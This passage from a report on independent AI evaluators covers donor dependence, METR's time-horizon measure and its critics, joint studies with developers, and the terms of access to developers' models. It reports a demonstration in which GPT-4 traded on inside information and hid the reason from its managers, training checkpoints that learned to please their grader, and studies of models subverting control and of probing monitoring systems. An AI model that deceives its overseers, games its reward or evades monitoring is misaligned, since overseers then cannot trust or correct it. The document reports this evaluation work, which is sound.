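|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Each donor | Study what donors care about | Many donors with different views |
| The developer under assessment | That developer | Keep the client happy | Several clients, no other business with them |
| Developers through a pool | The fund's managers | Suit the industry as a whole | Compulsory contributions, outside managers |
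| Government | Ministers or legislators | Suit the government of the day | Long funding terms, several governments |

Government money would remove the commercial motive, but a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome alarming results. Budgets also change with elections. An evaluator paid by several governments would be less exposed to either problem than one that relied on a single ministry.

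Illinois SB 315 will require large developers to be audited, but they will commission the audits themselves, so the audited company will still be the auditor's customer. Fathom's proposed licences would give evaluators a reason not to approve everything, because those that did could lose their right to operate. The strength of that incentive would depend on whether the licensing body checks evaluators' work and is willing to shut one down.

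For now, donations give a non-profit evaluator the most freedom to publish bad news about a developer. Donors may have strong opinions about AI, but most do not lose sales when a model fails a test.

### When the donors think alike

A field funded by donations can still become dependent on its donors if most of the money comes from a few people with similar beliefs. Campos and Schiff trace AI safety's culture to transhumanism, the rationalist community around Yudkowsky and, later, effective altruism. They argue that Open Philanthropy's grants let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels, which may also have shaped research agendas. Other critics have called the field a "near-monoculture".

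Concentrated funding is riskier in this field than in many others because mistakes are hard to detect. An environmental funder can measure water quality or carbon emissions, as Campos and Schiff observe. A funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has to rely on indirect signs of progress, and it chooses those signs based on its beliefs about where the danger lies. If the main funders share a mistaken belief, they may never discover it from their grantees' results.

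Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge funding decisions. Critics within the field thought the money had helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant might have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show how arguments about what would have happened otherwise can prevent agreement. The dispute also points to a problem with having one dominant funder, since a researcher who thought the grant was a serious error might have hesitated to say so while asking the same foundation for a salary.

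Still, donors with a common culture do not always agree. Campos and Schiff describe deep disputes over whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm, and whether to pause AI development altogether. Early funders also had few established experts to choose from. The field had no degree courses or proven track records, so they often had to back people without the usual credentials, and more cautious foundations might have funded almost nobody.

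Coefficient Giving tries to limit some conflicts of interest among its staff. It bars them from trading in companies on a restricted list, and encourages those considering a board seat to act as observers or offer feedback instead. These policies make it harder for staff to profit from grants, but they do not reduce grantees' dependence on Coefficient Giving.

METR's own list of supporters is now fairly broad. It includes the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, as well as funds closer to effective altruism. It does not name Coefficient Giving, although METR says it has many donors who are not listed. A long list can be misleading if one donor provides most of the money or if several rely on the same advisers. Someone checking an organisation's independence should ask what share its largest donor gives, and how many months it could keep going if that donor and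 its closest allies left at once.

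## Producing research that developers and officials use

Few ministers or company managers read technical papers closely. Research probably reaches them more easily if they can use it without reading the paper, as a number to track, a test to run or a demonstration to watch.

METR's time horizon is the best-known number of this kind. Anyone can repeat the finding that the best public models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and can check in six months whether the figure has risen.

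Developers spread a test themselves when they publish their models' scores on it. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, in January 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI have since reported scores on it when launching models. The test is cheap to run, and it gives a percentage that customers can compare with rival models' scores.

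Politicians can understand a demonstration quickly, without any statistics. In November 2023, delegates at Britain's AI Safety Summit, including ministers, saw one from Apollo Research. OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trader at an invented firm that was doing badly. It received a tip about a coming merger, bought the shares although its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from them. The researchers had designed the scenario to tempt the model, so the demonstration showed what GPT-4 could do under pressure, but not how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

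### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and scores on a replacement benchmark are of little use for measuring progress since the old one. METR wanted a scale that would cover both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures tasks by how long they take a person.

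They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a list of typed commands), take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

METR then timed skilled people with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary mean. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

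Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and software marked the results. METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

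Suppose a model's fitted curve is σ(6 − log₂ t), with t in minutes. The model's horizon is then 64 minutes, because log₂ 64 = 6.

| Task length | log₂ of minutes | 6 − log₂ t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 10 | −4 | 2% |

This invented model would reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 24 minutes, 2.6 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. The curves for real models are therefore flatter, which means these models fail at a fair number of short tasks while completing some long ones.

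The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At a 50 percent success rate, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

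### From one hour to 27

When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. A line fitted through the models in between showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

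The two rates are easier to compare as yearly growth. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

- Doubling every 7 months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year.
- Doubling every 3.6 months gives 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times a year.

Small differences in doubling time therefore change forecasts a great deal. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Models starting from 27 hours and improving at the newer rate would reach that horizon in under ten months, around September 2027. This simple calculation assumes that the rate holds and that METR can find tasks long enough to measure it.

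The size of the acceleration also depends on the trend line's start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more long tasks, left the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, so the faster growth comes from recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after that revision, already put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) used a large share of computing budgets. Ten months later, METR's figures showed no sign of that slowdown.

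### Who took it up

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, uses METR's time-horizon chart as a key reference, according to Fox in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the time horizon as one of four measures of progress and finds acceleration in three of them, mainly in programming and mathematics. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

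Other researchers have adapted the method to their own questions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. A long horizon on this measure would worry developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans.

Companies and investors watch the chart too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores. This is an awkward success for a safety organisation, since developers now want high scores on a measure of danger. All this attention is mostly evidence that people use the chart, rather than that it has changed their decisions.

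### Objections, and METR's replies

Critics object most often that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software scores every task, no task involves other agents and very few penalise mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

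That reply is a better defence of the trend than of the number of hours. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The November update added tasks that need judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Witkin is right that nobody should read the horizon as a measure of work in general. But the claim that it shows almost nothing of substance goes too far, because tenfold yearly growth on checkable software tasks matters a good deal in itself.

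Witkin also complains that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR answers that they were skilled professionals but lacked context on each task, as a new hire or freelancer would, so its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert on the project would need. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

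This may explain much of the gap between METR's figures and those from inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a horizon of roughly three hours, far below 27. But dividing 27 hours by 5 and by 18 gives 5.4 and 1.5 hours, and OpenAI's result falls between them. The calculation is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and the contractor ratio comes from very few jobs.

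The disagreement about growth is harder to explain away. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but more evidence of this kind would settle the question better than further argument about benchmark design. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gives another reason for caution. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of benchmark scores.

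Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at nearly the same rate. It does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reanalysed METR's data, assuming that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. On that assumption, a model with a 50 percent success rate on 64-minute tasks would reach 80 percent on tasks of about 21 minutes and 99 percent only on tasks of less than one minute. METR observed a wider gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, so the assumption may overstate the length of task that agents can complete reliably. A long 50 percent horizon is therefore weak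 evidence that an agent is suitable for a firm that cannot tolerate errors.

Statisticians have questioned the scale. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on the chart. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so "exponential" progress may partly reflect the choice of measure. METR's units at least have an everyday meaning, unlike those of an abstract index.

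Finally, a handful of long tasks can decide a leading model's score. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for models at the time. Many were in cybersecurity and machine learning, where developers were already working hard to train their models. Getting one or two more tasks right would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The estimates also became very uncertain as models outgrew the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. METR says it has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together. It has also kept adding longer tasks.

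METR publishes its analysis code and data, so others can make this kind of criticism. It also publicly reports its mistakes, including a statistical error that it corrected in March 2026. An organisation that wants officials to rely on a number should expect to spend years maintaining it.

### Research written with developers

Some questions need material that only a developer has. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study of whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whatever grades them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Versions from later in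 training followed the grader more often.

No outsider could have done this alone, because developers do not release half-trained models. OpenAI gained a way to check for a fault in its own training, along with the work of a team that had thought about the problem for years. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alexander Meinke of Apollo proposed the research direction and his colleague Axel Højmark ran the main experiments. The two wrote the paper's eight sections. Jenny Nitishinskaya led the work at OpenAI and did most of the training.

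That division is reassuring about who drew the conclusions, and the result was unflattering to OpenAI. But o3 was more than a year old by then, so admitting a fault in an early version did the company little harm. A developer can influence joint research well before the conclusions are written, by choosing which models to share, how much computing power to provide and which follow-up questions to support. It can also leave out inconvenient details without outsiders noticing.

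An outside assessment can be more open than a jointly written paper about what has been left out. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A jointly written paper normally has no such notice, because the co-authors agree on the text among themselves. A non-profit can reduce the problem by agreeing with the developer, before the work starts, that it may publish negative results and list anything the developer asked it to omit.

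Joint work can also involve several developers. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Because two rival developers took part, neither could steer the paper alone, though both might prefer topics that reveal no commercial secrets.

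This kind of theoretical work does not always need a developer's involvement. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, used a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could prevail even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough. Non-profits can do such work themselves and ask developers for access only for the experiments that test it.

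### Findings that lose their limits

Results that spread easily tend to lose their qualifications. Kwa and colleagues wrote that, if their results carried over to real work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that many readers took this as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. Second Thoughts itself considered the study evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

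In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus described the alarm that followed online, much of it from people who mentioned neither the chart's 50 percent success rate nor its restriction to software. METR's staff have tried to calm such reactions. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were overinterpreting the chart in several ways.

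Similarly, Newsroom America described METR's assessment of Anthropic as a heavily redacted study claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, and said it had sparked fears of runaway self-improvement. METR had written that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to weigh it.

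METR has thought more than most organisations about how its findings might be misread. In July 2025 it reported that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, and it included a table showing which conclusions the study did not support. The next month it published notes on the tradeoffs in communicating surprising or nuanced findings. Its time-horizon page also answers common misreadings at length. But people share screenshots of the chart without the explanations, so the most important limits have to be in the chart or the headline figure. For example, "half of 27-hour software tasks" is clumsier than "27 hours" but much harder to misuse.

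### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A test can also become widely used while measuring the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper by researchers from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, examined whether benchmarks meant to measure safety did so. The researchers combined each model's results on general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with the model's results on each safety benchmark. They found that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability.

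"Safetywashing", the word in the paper's title, is the researchers' term for presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. If a supposed safety score rises whenever a model gets bigger, a developer can announce a safer model without doing any safety work. Scores for truthfulness and alignment were among those that rose with capability. Scores for bias, and for whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were much less closely tied to it. More capable models tended to do worse on safety tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and help with weapons.

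A benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may really tell fewer falsehoods, and users benefit whatever the cause. The finding matters for where a safety organisation should spend its effort, since developers will improve capability anyway. The study also concluded that alignment theory was a counterproductive guide for research, but correlations between test scores cannot support such a broad claim.

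The argument also applies, awkwardly, to the Center for AI Safety's own successful test of knowledge and reasoning, Humanity's Last Exam. Its makers picked questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Developers have a reason to advertise high scores, because they make a model look clever. The exam may help officials see how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has made AI safer.

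The center and Scale AI followed the study with a benchmark built to avoid the problem. MASK, released in March 2025, first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutral questions. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by having it play a company's press officer. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the belief, so a model cannot improve its score simply by knowing more. In the first tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

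xAI took MASK up in August 2025, when its risk policy set a limit on how often its models could lie on the test. The limit was half the time.

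## Agreeing terms of access with a developer

Before studying an unreleased model or a company's internal safeguards, an evaluator has to agree with the developer on what it may examine, whom it may question and how much it may publish. Poor terms can make good testing useless. The evaluator might find a serious fault but have no right to report it, or miss the fault because it never saw the records that would have revealed it.

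### From informal pilots to embedded teams

In 2023 METR's staff tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later described these tests as informal pilots that should not be called audits. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect the models' release. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and METR could not fine-tune them (train them further, which can bring out hidden abilities).

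In 2024 critics complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023, although many people in the field assumed that it routinely saw them before release.

By November 2025 OpenAI was using outside testers regularly, and it published excerpts from their contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gave some testers early versions of its models, the written record of a model's reasoning, or versions without safeguards. In return, testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts counted all outputs of unreleased models and the testers' own work as confidential, so results stayed secret until OpenAI agreed to release them. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it had cleared several by METR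 and Apollo Research. But the published clause did not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

Most of this testing took place remotely, through an interface to the model. Evaluators embedded in a company can also study how it monitors and uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research carried out the second assessment at OpenAI that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September Amodei and Altman promised to make such access a regular practice.

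The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later that month. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. On its single page, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
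- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator

According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories accepted that these measures might later become law. The board committee could help evaluators by letting them take a finding past the managers responsible for the problem. But the accord did not specify how outside reviews should work, so evaluators and companies had to negotiate the details.

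On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. On November 16 OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

### Weak and strong terms

An evaluator has to settle at least eight terms with the developer. Each term has a weak version that leaves the developer in control and a strong version that lets the evaluator reach and report its own conclusions.

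| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer sets one narrow question | The evaluator chooses what to investigate and can follow unexpected leads |
| Models and documents | The public model, for a few days | Unreleased models, training records and monitoring logs, for as long as the work needs |
| Staff interviews | Only employees the developer has approved | Private conversations with any employee who is willing |
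| Security | Broad rules on whom the evaluator may talk to or work for | Rules aimed at particular leaks |
| Payment | A fee that depends on the developer's satisfaction | No fee, or one that someone else sets and pays |
| Redaction | The developer removes anything it calls confidential | The developer removes narrow kinds of information, and the evaluator can object in public |
| Publication | The developer approves the text | The developer checks the facts by a deadline |
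| Withdrawal | Access can end at any time, and the findings stay secret | The developer gives notice and reasons, and the evaluator can publish what it has found |

### What the evaluator may examine

OpenAI's agreement with METR has a useful but narrow scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. The two organisations also plan an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on what it will cover.

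The other agreements are similarly specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which a team of six will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo will test whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, risks and incidents.

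Once the scope is clear, the evaluator has to decide how deeply it needs to see into the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can question the model and read its answers, and learns little else about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
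- **AL2:** the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receives substantial technical information. This would suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- **AL3:** the evaluator sees all the internal workings, can fine-tune the model and receives comprehensive information. This would suit a very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluator's results.

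The levels would help evaluators in Europe, because the EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. The number of days also matters. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments last more than 20 working days. An evaluator with more time can repeat tests and fix faults in them, so it is less likely to miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

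Internal records can be even harder to obtain than models. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps that they might have missed if they had known less about what records to expect.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues sensibly suggest that the developer should supply whatever the evaluator asks for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. An evaluator can obtain a good deal this way even without office space. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

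### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an evaluator what it has failed to ask about. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

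OpenAI's rules are much tighter. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx observed that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

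Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake, but it also alerts the company to every awkward claim Apollo wants to publish, and perhaps to which employee made it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An evaluator that has to accept such a rule should insist on the same right.

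Even a generous interview policy will fail if employees are afraid to use it. On October 9, while companies and evaluators were negotiating access, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

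The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In a later post, quoted by thezvi, Balesni wrote that outside assessors had been bargaining with OpenAI that same week for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

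The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have had a genuine rule about sensitive information and enforced it in a way that frightened people who hadn't broken it. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff now have reason to be cautious with assessors. An access agreement should therefore state what employees may tell the evaluator, and the developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. A public letter from evaluators, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October, also asked for protection from retaliation.

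### Security and payment

Developers worry that evaluators will pass commercial secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, since someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out how large the model is. Reuters reported that companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Either measure could do more harm than good. Staff are unlikely to speak frankly in front of an observer. A ban on working elsewhere would reduce the number of evaluators available in a field that already has few qualified people, and if it applied to whole organisations, no evaluator could compare one company's current safeguards with another's.

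Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend more targeted measures, including vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Working on site can make security easier, because a developer can show evaluators material in its offices that it would not send out.

Evaluators can ask for more access if they already protect secrets well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also discloses its security failures. Its *Updates* records that attackers stole a key to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

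At a minimum, an evaluator's fee should not depend on its findings. OpenAI's 2025 terms meet this condition. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and accepts that some will decline. Evaluators that accept a fee should also make sure they can disclose it, because OpenAI's standard contract treats its own terms as confidential.

### Redaction and approval

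Publication rights caused the hardest arguments of the autumn. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

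Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information from reports but did not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

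Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a company's method of training models for long tasks may be valuable to competitors and may also explain why its models cheat. If the developer alone decides which facts to remove from a critical report, it can weaken the report without disputing its conclusions.

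The best agreements make the developer justify each redaction. According to Reuters, Anthropic can require METR to remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions, so they can judge how much weight to give to what remains. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot.

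A right of approval is more restrictive than a right of redaction because it lets the developer withhold a whole report. The table lists Anthropic's three tiers alongside two of OpenAI's agreements.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One narrow subject: for SecureBio, the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited | Only with Anthropic's approval |
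| Anthropic, second tier | Set for each evaluator | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models subvert control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
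| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety documents; approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Transluce's restriction is serious because OpenAI may not have released its most capable models.

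Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood then changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. A contract can't remove that fear completely, but an evaluator can reduce its effect by agreeing with the developer before the work starts that the developer may correct facts but not comment on tone.

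### If the company withdraws

A developer can usually end voluntary access when it likes. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 requires confidentiality for two years, and for trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. If a developer ended access halfway through an evaluation under such a contract, the evaluator could be left with worrying results that it had no right to publish.

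Most of these agreements are short, so a developer that wants to end one rarely needs to do more than let it expire. If OpenAI dislikes Apollo's reports, it can let their four-month agreement run out. OpenAI and Transluce have said that they intend to carry out a longer second assessment in early 2027, but they could drop that plan much more easily than a contract.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of dependence in 12 African evaluation projects. It distinguishes who designed each evaluation from who controlled the computing power, funding and model access it relied on. Projects whose leaders designed the work but did not control those resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small and most of the projects did not involve frontier developers' secrets, but the distinction applies well to embedded evaluators. For example,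 METR can choose its methods at Anthropic, but Anthropic owns the laptops, offices and models.

A strong agreement would require the developer to give notice and a written reason before ending access. It would let the evaluator announce that it had lost access and publish its findings up to that point, subject to the usual redactions. It would also let the evaluator appeal to someone other than the managers it had criticised, such as the board committee that the White House accord requires.

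### Proposed standards

Shared standards would save each evaluator from negotiating these terms alone. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should ideally see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over what the evaluation covers, which methods it uses and how the results are presented. A contract that lets the developer approve the final text is hard to reconcile with the evaluator's control over presentation.

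*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes standards for auditing whole companies. Its four assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what the evaluator receives. The lowest assurance level matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

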